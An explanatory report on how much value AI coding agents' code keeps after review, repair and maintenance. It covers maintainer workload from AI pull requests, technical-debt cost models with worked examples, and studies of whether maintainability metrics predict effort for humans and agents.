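# The net value of AI coding agents' work after review, repair and maintenance

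## Background: how agent-written code is produced, merged and maintained

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a codebase, edits files and runs tests by itself to carry out a request. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) describes how an agent works in a loop. A language model picks an action, such as opening a file or running a command, then ordinary software executes it and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the task counts as complete. Agents take on whole tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, whereas older completion assistants helped developers with single lines or blocks of code.

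AI companies and researchers mostly score agents on whether they finish a task. SWE-bench, for years the standard test, gives an agent a real bug report from an open-source project and runs tests on its fix. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that models' scores rose from the low single digits to near-perfect in two years. But software continues to cost money after it is written, because people review, release, repair and adapt it to new needs, often for many years. They increasingly use agents for that work too. We don't yet know how much of the gain from writing code faster remains after subtracting those costs.

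### From a request to a merged change

Suppose an open-source invoicing program shows a table of invoices, and a user wants a button that exports the table to a spreadsheet file. This is a small task. Anthropic's example of a task for an inexperienced employee is repairing an export button. The program's code is stored in a repository, a folder of files with a record of every change made to them. The repository is on GitHub, a hosting site that Microsoft owns.

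The user opens an issue, a public note describing a bug or a requested feature. A maintainer, one of the people who decide what enters the project and keep its code working, then decides whether the program should have such a button. This takes a few minutes, often of volunteer time, and no task score includes it because a benchmark's designers choose the tasks in advance. The omission matters because correct code can still solve the wrong problem, or a problem nobody has. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026), a maintainer of the open-source database engine Apache DataFusion, reports still seeing a lot of AI-generated code like this, and adds that people writing by hand commonly produce it too.

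Someone then gives the issue to an agent. The agent searches the repository for the code that draws the table, writes a function that turns the rows into a file, and adds the button. It then runs the project's test suite, a set of small programs that check whether the code behaves correctly. If a test fails, the agent edits the code and tries again. Whoever started the run pays for the model's computation and spends some time on instructions and corrections. A task score records the outcome of this step and sometimes the computing bill, but rarely the person's time.

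When the agent finishes, it saves its work as a commit, a labelled entry in the repository's history, and opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that the maintainers review before it enters the project. GitHub usually runs the test suite again, on machines that the project or a sponsor provides. A benchmark task is scored as a success if its tests pass, and the score covers nothing after that. In a live project, the machine time is also a cost. DataFusion's test jobs once started within a minute or two. Lamb recounts that in autumn 2026 so many AI-generated pull requests arrived that jobs waited more than seven hours on some days, and the project moved the test runs onto the contributors' own GitHub allowances.

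A person then has to read the code for the export button and judge whether it is right in cases that the tests omit, such as an invoice with no date or a customer name containing a comma, and whether the next developer will understand it. Much of this work falls to someone other than the person who wanted the change. Lamb says that creating a pull request now takes much less effort than reviewing one. DataFusion had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October, and one account opened 12 in under three hours. One change arrived with more than 1,200 altered lines, and after several rounds of requests the project merged a version of 191 lines. If both versions pass the tests, they get the same task score.

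The amount of review that agent-written code gets varies a great deal. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) looked at 6,819 accepted agent pull requests and found review comments on only 1,501 of them. Most of the others may have been fine already, or people may have merged them without much scrutiny; the count doesn't show which. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes how some agents may respond to a reviewer's request for a change by adding a commit and replying with a comment. The repair then takes computation and a second reading, but no human rewriting.

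Code review is also partly automated. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer reads every proposed change before it can merge, and the company estimates that such a reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. It is less clear whether automated review reduces human work overall. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Tunc, 2026) studied projects that adopted GitHub's AI reviewer after its introduction in 2025. Review of human pull requests became more efficient, but more pull requests came in, those from bots took longer to review and merge, and the total burden on maintainers rose.

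After review, the maintainer either merges the pull request (accepts it into the project's main code) or closes it. Even a closed pull request has taken up somebody's attention. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) reports that earlier researchers annotated rejected agent pull requests by hand and found that most had failed because reviewers abandoned them, they duplicated other work, or the build or tests failed. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) examined pull requests that maintainers had openly flagged as low-value AI output. Maintainers rarely merged these and typically closed them within three days, so each one probably took little of their time, and the burden comes from the number of them.

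### After the merge

The export button reaches users with the next release, when a maintainer packages the main code as a numbered version and publishes it. Nobody benefits from the button until then. Release also brings the first repair work that nobody could see during review. A user reports that their spreadsheet program garbles accented letters, and a maintainer has to reproduce the fault and fix it.

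Some months later, the project adds a tax-number column to its invoices, and a developer has to find the export code, work out how it behaves and extend it. If the export relies on a dependency, an outside library that the program needs to run, someone must install new versions as they appear, and quickly when one fixes a security flaw. If the project eventually replaces the whole invoice screen, someone removes the button, its tests and any library that only the button used, after checking that nothing else relies on them.

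Whoever maintains the code at the time has to do all of this work, either themselves or by starting agent runs and reviewing the results. In a company, they may be on a different team from the one that asked for the button. A score from the original task doesn't account for any of this work.

### Same tests, different later work

Two agents could both add the export button and pass every test, and still leave the project with quite different futures.

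Suppose the first agent notices that the program already has a function for formatting dates and amounts on printed invoices. It reuses that function, writes the file with the programming language's built-in tools, and changes nothing else. The second agent misses the existing function and writes its own copy. It also adds a large spreadsheet library to produce a simple file. To make room for the button, it changes the code that draws tables throughout the program, and as a result the customer list no longer keeps the user's sort order. All the tests still pass because none of them covers that feature.

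Each of these choices costs something different:

- The duplicated formatting code costs nothing until the format changes. Then a developer has to edit two places, and one who does not know about the second will leave printed and exported invoices showing different amounts.
- The library needs updates for as long as it stays, whether or not anyone touches the button. Some of those updates will change how the library works and force edits to the program.
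- The lost sorting is a regression, behaviour that used to work and that a later change has broken. Users meet it first. A maintainer then has to trace the complaint back to a pull request that was supposedly about exporting.

Programmers call this sort of burden technical debt, meaning extra future work that comes from how someone wrote the code. The work of fixing it is the principal, here perhaps an hour to replace the copied function with the original. The extra work of leaving it in place is the interest, here the second edit each time the format changes. If the format never changes, the copy accrues no interest, and leaving it alone is the right decision. Maintainability, which means how easily and safely people can understand and change code, saves or costs money only when somebody has to work on that code.

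In DataFusion, for example, several contributors sent patches to the part of the engine that plans nested queries, each adding a special case for a new kind of query. Lamb reports that each patch also introduced a batch of bugs that produced wrong results. The maintainers stopped accepting such patches and began designing a general solution, which was the work the special cases had put off.

All of this applies to human programmers too. A hurried human could easily write the second version of the button, and a good agent could write the first. Agents can also reduce technical debt. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and that the supervising engineer estimated the work would have taken a person four years.

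### Gross and net value

The gross value of a contribution is its benefit when it is finished. For the export button, that is the time users save by not copying invoices by hand. Net value is gross value minus the costs of production, review, repair and maintenance, compared with what would have happened without the agent.

An agent's net contribution depends on whether a developer would otherwise have written the same button. If so, users would have had their export anyway, and the agent's contribution is the hours saved in writing the button, plus or minus any difference in review and upkeep. If nobody would have written it, the agent gets credit for the whole benefit, less every later hour spent on the button. Anthropic's 800 fixes appear to be valuable work that nobody would otherwise have done, but much other new work is worth less. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit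 METR, describes colleagues generating tools they would never have bothered to write by hand, and considers a scenario in which such code has only 5% to 20% of the value of normal code.

Net value can also be higher than the gross figure suggests. An agent's code may take less work to maintain than a person's would have, or agents may later be able to maintain even clumsy code with little effort.

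### Agents in late 2026, and who needs a net figure

Agents now draft a large part of the world's new code. In September 2026, more than 40% of pull requests on GitHub began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub's annual activity report, *Octoverse* (2026). EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) gives the September number as 110 million, about six times the March count. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. These figures measure production, but people with quite different interests need to know how much value remains after review, repair and maintenance.

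A firm that buys coding agents can see its bill and the increase in merged code, but it can't tell from either whether its software has become cheaper to own. Anthropic warns that its eightfold rise in merged code per engineer almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Similarly, participants in a survey that METR (2026) published in May reported a median threefold change in speed from AI tools, but only a 1.4- to 2-fold change in the value of their work.

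Open-source maintainers need to know the net value of agent-written code because they do the later work on it, often without pay, while strangers can produce it with almost no effort. A Linux Foundation survey, which Zorz (2026) reports in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, found that AI slop affects large projects most and that their maintainers' top concern is burnout. DataFusion now limits contributors without write access to three open pull requests at a time. Experience varies between projects, however. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, De Icaza (2026) estimates that about 80% of the pull requests to SwiftTerm, a terminal emulator library, involve AI, and says that AI fixes have improved over the past year from flatly wrong or superficial to roughly right. A maintainer in that position would lose out by refusing AI contributions.

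The third group is researchers who estimate how much AI is speeding up AI development. METR had eleven weeks of access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

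That estimate is based on what the models can do, so it already includes any time Anthropic's staff lost to bad code over the period. Estimates based on the amount of code don't account for that lost time. Kwa uses a simple economic model to show how much this can matter. In the model, a researcher's total output rises by a factor of M^β, where M is the growth in code output and β is the share of working time spent coding before AI. If M is 8 and β is one half, output rises about 2.8-fold. But if AI makes code 1.83 times as long for the same function, the true growth in code is only about 4.4-fold. A version of the model in which AI speeds up important code less than routine code then gives a gain of roughly 1.8 to 2.1. The 1.83 figure is shaky because it comes from ten developers using early-2025 tools, and Kwa's own central estimate of the gain is around 2.5. The calculation also assumes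 that the new code is as good as the old, which many, but not all, of Anthropic's staff think is now about right.

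## A cost model for net value

Adding up the later costs of something like the export button takes a formula, and much of the vocabulary comes from the programmer Ward Cunningham. In the early 1990s he worked on WyCash, a program that helped institutions manage short-term securities. *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (Cunningham, 1992) compares shipping first-time code to going into debt. A little debt speeds up development if the team soon repays it with a rewrite. Until then, the time programmers spend on "not-quite-right code" counts as interest, and enough unpaid debt can bring an engineering organization to a standstill.

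Some programmers took this as permission to write bad code now and tidy it later. Cunningham rejects that reading in *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, the transcript of a 2009 video. He favoured releasing software early to learn from it, provided that the code reflected the team's understanding at the time, because otherwise it would be hard to rework later. Researchers now use the term more broadly. *Quantifying Technical Debt* (Perera, Tempero and colleagues, 2023) quotes a definition that covers any design or code that is convenient in the short term but makes future changes more costly or impossible. An agent's needless copy of a function can count as debt under this definition, even if nobody chose to take a shortcut.

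### Principal and interest

*Technical Debt* (Fowler, 2019) gives the example of a feature that would take four days to add to a well-organized program but takes six because the program's structure is confusing. The extra two days are the interest on the debt, and the five days it would take to clean up the structure are the principal. Cleaning up first isn't worth it for a single feature, because the total would be nine days instead of six. For three such features, cleaning up first takes 17 days in total, compared with 18 without the cleanup.

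The general rule is to repay technical debt when the principal is smaller than all the interest still to come. But nobody can total that interest without knowing how long the software will last, as *Identification and Measurement of Technical Debt Requirements in Software Development* (2021) points out. The usual solution is to pick a date and count interest only up to then. If the interest saved by that date covers the principal, the repair will also be worthwhile if the software lasts longer.

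### The value of one contribution

Interest is only part of what code costs after a merge, since clean code needs upkeep too. The full sum for one contribution is:

N = B − P − R − Σ dᵗmₜ

B is the benefit to users over the code's life. P is the cost of producing the code, including the computing bill and the time spent instructing the agent, and R is the cost of review. The last term is the cost of repair and maintenance, where mₜ is the expected cost in month t and Σ adds up the monthly costs from the merge until someone deletes the code. The discount factor d is slightly below 1, so an hour of work next year counts for a little less than an hour today. All the terms need the same unit, such as money or hours of work.

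The net value of using the agent is the difference between two of these sums:

V = N(agent) − N(alternative)

Anyone using the formula has to state the alternative. If a human would have written the same button by the same date, B cancels out, and V is the production cost saved minus any extra cost of review and upkeep. If nobody would have written it, N(alternative) is zero and V equals N(agent), which includes no credit for saved writing time.

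Suppose a human would otherwise have written the button. In this invented example, the agent saves 6 hours of writing, but its code takes 1 hour longer to review and needs 0.3 hours more upkeep each month than the human version would. The project is 5 hours ahead at the merge, and the extra upkeep uses up that gain after about 17 months (5 / 0.3 = 16.7). From then on, the agent's version has taken more total time than the human's would have. Even discounting future upkeep at 1% a month moves break-even only to a little past 18 months.

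The code's lifespan matters more. If the project deletes the button after 12 months, the extra upkeep takes 3.6 hours, leaving a net gain of 1.4 hours. Break-even also comes later, at about month 27, if the extra upkeep halves after month 6, perhaps because a better agent takes over the work. The first six months use up 1.8 hours of the gain, and the remaining 3.2 hours cover about 21 more months at 0.15 hours a month.

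The result depends most on the extra monthly upkeep, which is also the hardest figure to know. At 0.1 hours a month, the gain lasts more than four years, but at 1 hour it lasts five months. If the agent writes clearer code or better tests than the human would have, the extra upkeep is negative and the gain grows every month.

The upkeep figure is also an average. An expected 0.3 hours a month might be a one-in-ten chance each month of a three-hour job. About 28% of such contributions would then need no extra work in their first year, so a firm that checks only a few could easily misjudge the average upkeep.

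### Shore's model of a whole team

In a team, the same people often write new code and maintain old code, so upkeep takes time away from new work. James Shore, a software consultant, modelled this in 2026. Shore, in *You Need AI That Reduces Maintenance Costs*, makes these assumptions:

- The team stays the same size and does all necessary maintenance before any new work.
- Each month spent writing code leads to 10 days of maintenance in the following year and 5 days in every year after that, for as long as the code exists. Nobody deletes any.
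- An agent arrives after 36 months. It changes how fast the team writes code, and perhaps how much upkeep the new code needs, but the team carries out maintenance no faster than before.

The 10 and 5 days are what an imagined crowd of developers might estimate, though Shore says they roughly fit the startups he advised. Without an agent, the team spends less than half its time on new work after 31 months, and about an eighth after ten years. The share drops below half at month 68 if upkeep is halved, and at month 10 if it is doubled.

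The table shows what happens if the agent doubles the speed of writing. The 5 and 19 months are Shore's results. The other figures come from running his inputs month by month, assuming 260 working days a year.

| Upkeep per unit of new code | Monthly new work falls back to its level before the agent | Monthly new work falls below that of a team without an agent | Total new work since month 36 falls below that of a team without an agent |
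|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | After 5 months | After about 7 months | After about 23 months |
| Unchanged | After 19 months | After about 48 months | Not within the ten years |
| Halved | After about 45 months | Never | Never |

Shore labels the crossing in the middle row "net negative after 40 months", but it falls at month 86 on his graph, which is 50 months after adoption. Calculating it from his inputs gives about 48 months.

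"Net negative" is also misleading here because it describes only the monthly pace. When the two teams' monthly output becomes equal, the team with the agent has produced about 20.7 months' worth of new work since adoption, and the other team about 15.3. The team with the agent has slowed down because it has more software to maintain. Whether it is worse off depends on how useful the extra software is. The loss in the top row is harder to dispute because, after two years, that team has also produced less in total.

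Shore concludes that a team writing code twice as fast needs code that takes half as much work to maintain. The team needs that reduction to keep the whole speed-up permanently, and in the bottom row its monthly output stays at twice that of the team without an agent. A much smaller reduction in maintenance work can still give a team a net gain.

These break-evens assume that the agent speeds up writing but not maintenance. If it also halves the time needed for all maintenance, including work on old code, while new code is no cleaner, monthly new work more than triples on adoption. It then stays above two and a half times that of the team without an agent for the rest of the ten years. Shore mentions this possibility but doesn't plot it. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?*, a 2026 simulation study, includes something similar. In its model, new features and bug fixes add to technical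 debt each period, and a refactoring agent, which restructures code without changing what it does, removes some of it.

Justin Duke, who runs the newsletter company Buttondown, accepts most of Shore's argument but thinks teams can choose what to use agents for. In Applied Cartography's *Just aim the cannon correctly*, he reports outsized returns from spending most of his agent-assisted time in 2026 on speeding up routine development work, removing dependencies and having agents diagnose problems. He sees the damage Shore describes in organizations that use agents only to add features. This is one company's experience, but Shore's evidence that agents raise upkeep is also thin, because he cites only his general reading of the news.

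In the model, a team that stops using its agent, for instance because the price goes up, loses the speed at once but still has to maintain all the extra code. In Shore's version with doubled upkeep, a team that gives up its agent two years after adopting it ends the ten years with less time for new work than if it had never used one.

### Cheaper repair in the future

Shore's upkeep rate stays fixed for ten years, while agents have been improving every few months. Duffield (2026), in *Negative-interest tech debt*, argues that a bad design decision may be easier to fix in six months than it is today, even after a lot of new code depends on it. Companies that believe this should probably worry less about debt and ship more features, though Duffield calls this a gamble. In *Stop worrying about technical debt*, Graham describes a similar practice of having each new frontier model first search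 the company's code for security, performance and quality problems that older models missed.

Duffield uses "interest" to mean growth in the cost of the repair, which Fowler calls the principal. The principal can shrink while the debt still causes extra work every month. Waiting another month is worthwhile only if the principal shrinks by more than the cost of that month's extra work.

Suppose a repair would take 10 hours today, the flaw adds 0.3 hours of work a month, and better agents halve the repair time every year. Waiting a month shortens the repair by about 0.56 hours, which is more than the work the flaw adds, so it makes sense to wait. The best time to do the repair is after about 11 months, when it takes 5.3 hours. The flaw will have added 3.3 hours of work by then, for a total of 8.6 hours, modestly less than the 10 hours needed today. If people rarely touch the code and the flaw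 adds only 0.05 hours a month, the best time is about three and a half years away and the total falls to about 3 hours. But if other code keeps building on the flaw, so that the repair job grows as fast as agents improve, waiting doesn't shorten the repair and the flaw keeps adding work each month.

So far, messy code seems to raise the cost of running agents only slightly. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, built six pairs of programs that behaved the same but differed in how clean their code was. They ran Claude Code on 33 tasks, ten times on each version. The agent passed about 91% of the tests on the cleaner code and 92% on the messier code, but used 7% to 8% fewer tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) on the cleaner code. The results varied a lot, and on 11 of the 27 main tasks the cleaner version needed more input tokens.

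In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026) had agents review and repair 465 agent-written pull requests. Token costs were 3.5% to 6.1% lower for each extra point on CodeHealth, a ten-point quality score. This implies that a typical healthy pull request, scoring 9.7, costs roughly 22% to 35% less than a typical unhealthy one, scoring 2.8. The association disappeared when they adjusted for file size, so long files may account for most of it. Trivedi and Schmitt work for a company that sells code-quality tools, and one of the CodeHealth researchers works for the company that sells CodeHealth, so if anything they had a commercial reason to find larger effects. Neither study followed a codebase as technical debt built up over years.

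In Applied Cartography's *Tech debt is weird*, Duke replies to Duffield that tokens cost money, so fixing debt with agents is still an expense, and that rivals can use the same agents, which makes each new feature worth less. Models now write more of Buttondown's code and it has less debt than before, but Duke says that this took deliberate effort and that models add debt by default. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (2026), an experience report on one AI-assisted project, describes an episode consistent with that last point. A developer proposed putting the project's scoring rules into one shared structure, and the AI assistant advised against it as over-engineering. The project ended up with copies of the logic in many places, and every later change had to touch all of them.

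*The Subprime Technical Debt Crisis*, a pseudonymous blog post by One Happy Fellow, describes a cycle in which each better model repairs some of the old technical debt but also lets the team write even more code, up to the limit of what the model can handle. Once models stop improving, nothing can repair the remaining debt cheaply. This outcome is possible, but it requires teams to spend nearly all of each improvement on new features. A team that does a thorough clean-up with every new model would avoid much of the problem.

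It is less clear what happens if people stop reading the code. *Does code quality still matter* (Seemann, 2026) suggests that duplicated code is a problem mainly because people can't find every copy, and an agent may be able to. But agents could have their own limits, which could lead to kinds of debt that no human can diagnose. Seemann says he doesn't know which will happen. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) argues that AI may reduce technical debt while teams lose track of how their software works and why they built it that way. This loss can be costly even when nobody wants to change anything. Duke's example is an outage that takes twice as long to fix because nobody understands the part that failed.

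Cheaper repair is therefore a good reason to postpone work on a flaw that stays contained and people rarely touch, such as the export button's copied formatting function. It is a much weaker reason to leave a bad data format in place while other code starts to depend on it.

### Short-lived code and earlier delivery

A team may also never have to repay. The blogger apenwarr (2013), in *It's a bird, it's a plane, it's*, observes that the debt on a project disappears when people stop maintaining it, and suggests the name "technical venture capital". Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari (2026), in *Strategic Technical Debt*, turn this idea into a rule for a startup testing a product that may fail. Building it quickly and badly pays if:

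Cᵣ − Cₛ > δ[pD + (1 − p)ΔΠ]

Cᵣ is the cost of a robust build, and Cₛ is the cost of a shortcut. D is the later cost of bringing the shortcut up to standard, p is the chance that the product succeeds, and δ discounts future costs. ΔΠ is the extra value the team could salvage from the robust version if the product fails.

Suppose the robust build takes 100 hours, the shortcut takes 40, and repairing the shortcut would take another 90. If the product has a 30% chance of success and needs the repair only if it succeeds, the expected repair is 27 hours without discounting. That is less than the 60 hours saved, so the shortcut is better. But suppose the team plans to try a different product after a failure, and the robust build would leave it with parts worth 50 hours more. The 70% chance of failure then adds 35 hours to the 27, and the total of 62 hours exceeds the 60 saved, so the robust build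 is better.

If agents cut the building time for both versions to a quarter, the shortcut saves only 15 hours. Unless repair also gets faster, that saving no longer covers the expected 27 hours of repair, so under the rule the team should build the robust version from the start.

Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari exclude what they call toxic debt, which can harm the team whether or not the product succeeds, such as an unpatched security hole or missing backups. They also warn about shortcuts in code that other code depends on, because the repair grows with the product. They have not yet tested this theory on real projects. Anderson, Parker and Tan (2025), in *The Hidden Costs of Coding With Generative AI*, reach a similar practical view from interviews and their own economic modelling. They consider AI-generated code relatively safe in prototypes, which usually need major revision anyway, and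 much riskier in old, complex systems.

Earlier delivery can justify debt even in code that lasts. Suppose the agent's export button arrives two months before the human version would have, and saves the program's users a total of 2 hours a month. That adds 4 hours to the benefit, so the project starts 9 hours ahead instead of 5, and break-even moves from month 17 to month 30. The extra 4 hours count only if the shortcut does bring the release forward. Fowler thinks teams often get this wrong, because within weeks messy code starts to slow down the features they are rushing to finish.

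## Measures of maintainability and how well they predict cost

The cost model's result depends most on the extra monthly upkeep, which nobody can observe when the code is merged. Programmers therefore use stand-ins, mostly scores that a tool can calculate from the code within minutes. These scores help to estimate net value only if they predict how much work the code will later need.

### How the measures work

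Thomas McCabe introduced cyclomatic complexity in 1976 to count the paths through a function. SonarSource's *Understanding measures and metrics* gives the formula as 1 plus the number of conditional branches. Each `if` or loop adds a point, and so does each "and" or "or" in a condition. The score shows roughly how many tests a function needs, but it is a poor guide to how hard the function is to read. Campbell's *Cognitive Complexity, Because Testability != Understandability* gives an example of two functions that both score 4, a simple one that turns a number into a word and one that adds up prime numbers using a loop inside another loop.

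Campbell's company, SonarSource, designed cognitive complexity to fix this. The measure adds a point for each break in the code's top-to-bottom flow, such as a loop or an `if`, and another point for each level of nesting around that break. A list of simple alternatives adds only one point in total, however long it is. On this scale, the word function scores 1 and the prime function scores 7. Qt's *Metric-CognitiveComplexity* explains that changes of logical operator also count, so a condition that mixes "and" with "or" adds two points.

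Suppose the invoicing program shows the total of all paid invoices under the exported table:

```javascript
function exportTotal(invoices) {
  let total = 0;
  for (const inv of invoices) {
    if (inv.paid) {
      total += inv.amount;
    }
  }
  return total;
}
```

The loop adds 1 point of cognitive complexity and the `if` inside it adds 2. A user then asks for an optional start date, so that the total leaves out older invoices. A tidy edit adds `start` to the first line and changes the condition to `inv.paid && (!start || inv.date >= start)`. A bloated edit gives the same answers but repeats the loop:

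```javascript
function exportTotal(invoices, start) {
  let total = 0;
  if (start) {
    for (const inv of invoices) {
      if (inv.paid) {
        if (inv.date >= start) {
          total += inv.amount;
        }
      }
    }
  }
  if (!start) {
    for (const inv of invoices) {
      if (inv.paid) {
        total += inv.amount;
      }
    }
  }
  return total;
}
```

| Version | Lines | Cyclomatic complexity | Cognitive complexity |
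|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Tidy edit | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Bloated edit | 20 | 8 | 16 |

The bloated version's first half scores 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 for cognitive complexity, and its second half scores 1 + 2 + 3 = 6.

Duplication is the percentage of lines that belong to repeated blocks. SonarQube, SonarSource's code-checking tool, would report none in the bloated function. In most languages it counts a repeat only if at least 100 successive words and symbols match, spread over at least ten lines. It ignores differences in indentation and quoted text, but it would miss even a longer copy if the variables were renamed. Repeated code doesn't always add maintenance work. Kim and colleagues found that only 36% of the duplicated code in two Java projects needed consistent changes across the copies.

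A static-analysis warning is a possible defect or bad practice that a tool finds by reading code without running it. Teams usually compare projects by the number of warnings per thousand lines. Code churn is the share of recently written lines that developers soon change or delete, so measuring it requires the project's history. If an agent adds 200 lines and the team rewrites 50 of them within two weeks, churn is 25%, whether the team was repairing bad code or responding quickly to users. Some researchers use "code churn" to mean the total number of lines that developers add, delete or modify.

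The SQALE method gives each kind of warning an estimated repair time and adds up the times. In an example from SonarSource's *SQALE the ultimate quality model to assess technical debt*, four breaches of a rule, at ten minutes each, count as 40 minutes. The debt ratio is the total repair time divided by the time to develop the program, which SonarQube estimates at 30 minutes per line by default.

A small project of 4,000 lines might have 60 warnings that each take ten minutes to fix, 12 that take half an hour and 4 that take two hours. The repairs add up to 1,440 minutes. Development, at 30 minutes per line, comes to 120,000 minutes, so the debt ratio is 1.2%. SonarQube gives its best rating, A, to any ratio up to 5%.

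This looks like the principal from the cost model, but it is a rough figure. Most of the repair times are fixed guesses by SonarSource, according to a reply in *Metrics calculation*, a thread on the company's forum. The ratio also leaves out the interest, since a warning counts the same whether the code changes every week or never.

Agents also make the ratio's denominator, the estimated time to write the code, unreliable. If an agent rewrote the project in 8,000 lines without adding or removing a warning, the debt ratio would fall to 0.6%, although the team would have twice as much code to maintain. The estimate also assumes 30 minutes per line, or 16 lines in an eight-hour day. If a line now takes one minute to produce, the original project's ratio is 36%, which SonarQube rates D, the second-worst grade.

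### Predicting human effort

The best-known evidence that such scores matter comes from *Code Red* (Tornhill and Borg, 2022), which covers 30,737 files in 39 commercial codebases, with 6 to 12 months of records from each. Tornhill and Borg graded every file with CodeHealth, the ten-point score that combines signs of trouble such as very long functions and duplication. To estimate the time spent on each file, they matched the companies' task records with the history of code changes, counting from when a developer marked a task as in progress to the last commit for that task.

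Tasks took 124% longer on average in files scoring below 4 than in healthy files, which scored 8 or more. They took 78% longer in files scoring in between. The low-scoring files averaged 3.7 recorded defects, compared with 0.25 for healthy files, which is the source of the claim that bad code has 15 times as many defects. On average, the longest task in a low-scoring file took about nine times as long as the longest in a healthy one.

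These differences are large, but they don't show how much time a team would save by improving the score. Tornhill and Borg measured elapsed time, not hours of work, and assigned the same time to every file in a commit, even files a developer barely touched. Only 350 files, about 1%, were in the worst group. Causation could also run the other way, as they acknowledge, because repeated bug fixing may have made those files messy. Tornhill works for CodeScene, which sells the score, and all the codebases came from its customers.

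File size is the biggest difficulty, because longer files have more room for defects and the defects are counted per file, not per line. Tornhill and Borg checked whether size could explain the task times. The number of added lines had a correlation of only 0.13 with average task time, while CodeHealth had one of −0.58, so tasks tended to take less time in healthier files. But they checked each separately and didn't adjust the main comparisons for file size.

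A smaller but much more controlled experiment points the other way. In *Quantifying the Effect of Code Smells on Maintenance Effort*, Sjøberg, Yamashita and colleagues used four Java systems that different companies had built to the same specification. They hired six professional developers, who each did the same three maintenance tasks on two of the systems over three to four weeks. An editor plug-in recorded how many seconds the developers spent on each file. The researchers then tested whether 12 code smells (common signs of poor design) predicted that time.

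Differences between developers, systems and rounds of work explained 15% of the variation in effort. Adding the 12 code smells raised this to 36%, then adding file size raised it to 42%, and adding the number of times the developer revised the file raised it to 58%. In that last model, none of the smells was significantly associated with more effort, and one was associated with less. Removing all the smells from the model left the figure at 58%. Files with at least one smell were about twice as long as files with none, so the smells had mostly been a proxy for file length.

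Adjusting for revisions may hide some of the extra effort that confusing code causes. Sjøberg and colleagues treat revisions as a sign of how well the developer worked, but confusing code can itself lead to failed attempts, which add revisions. When the model adjusted only for file size, a smell called Feature Envy, in which code relies heavily on data belonging to another part of the program, had a weak association with extra effort. That is one marginal result among 12, so it adds little evidence that smells predict effort.

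Adjusting for size is a bigger problem when judging agents. Size is a confounder if the job requires a long file, because the length isn't the author's fault. But when an agent writes 20 lines where 9 would do, the extra length is part of the harm. Comparing its function only with other 20-line functions leaves out the cost of maintaining the extra lines, which a buyer wants to know.

The four Java systems suggest that this cost is substantial. They did the same job but ranged from about 5,000 to 27,000 lines of code. The three tasks took an average of 11.5 hours on the smallest system, between 16 and 17 on the two middle ones, and 28.4 on the largest. Each system had only two or three runs, done by different people, so the exact ratio is unreliable. Still, the largest system had fewer smells per thousand lines than the smallest, roughly 6 compared with 9, so a ranking by smell density would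 have predicted that the largest would take less time to maintain.

Chowdhury, Holmes and colleagues (2022) argue in *Revisiting the debate* that dividing a code measure by size is a common mistake. They analysed about 730,000 functions from 47 open-source Java projects. Cyclomatic complexity per line tends to be higher in short functions, partly because every function starts with a complexity of one, so the division introduces a new link with size instead of removing the old one. When they included both size and complexity in a regression, complexity helped predict how much a function would change later. However, some measures stopped working in long functions. Nesting depth, for example, varies too little among them to tell them apart.

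That result covers how often and how much code changes, not how many hours the changes take. Churn, measured as total lines changed, is a reasonable substitute for hours in some human work. The two had a correlation of 0.59 in the files that Sjøberg's developers modified, but El Emam found a weaker correlation of 0.36 for bug fixes. These correlations probably don't hold for agents, which can rewrite hundreds of lines in a minute. *Code Smell Severity in Predictive Modeling* (2026), a review of 38 studies, finds that the separate effect of smells on measured effort is still inconsistent once researchers account for size and churn.

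The scores help people decide which files to look at first, and a steep rise in code size for the same features is a reason to expect more upkeep. But nobody can yet convert a worse score into hours a month for the cost model.

### Predicting the cost for agents

Agents and people may find different code difficult. Trivedi and Schmitt ran the most direct test of this, with their six pairs of cleaner and messier programs. For three pairs, they had agents worsen clean private codebases from SonarSource, their employer, by copying logic, merging functions and adding dead code. For the other three, they had agents clean up public codebases by addressing the warnings. The agents reran the test suites as they worked to check that each program still behaved the same.

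Claude Code, running the since superseded Claude Sonnet 4.6, then attempted the 33 tasks, for a total of 660 trials. The task descriptions named no files, so the agent had to find the relevant code itself, and hidden tests checked the result from outside the program. On the cleaner code, the agent had practically the same pass rate but used 7% to 8% fewer tokens and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited.

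Cleaner code reduced input tokens (what the agent reads) by 10.7% on tasks that spanned several parts of a program, but it didn't reduce them on tasks inside one dense function or class. Cleaning often meant splitting a big function into smaller ones, which gave the agent more places to read and edit.

Two tasks illustrate when splitting up code helps. In the BCEL library, the cleaning agent had replaced two functions several hundred lines long with short ones that called named helpers. The agent doing the task could search for the right helper by name, and it used 35% fewer input tokens. In another program, Genie, the cleaning agent had added helpers around the difficult code but left that code unchanged, and input tokens rose by 8%. These single results are unreliable because the most expensive of ten identical runs typically cost about 2.5 times as much as the cheapest.

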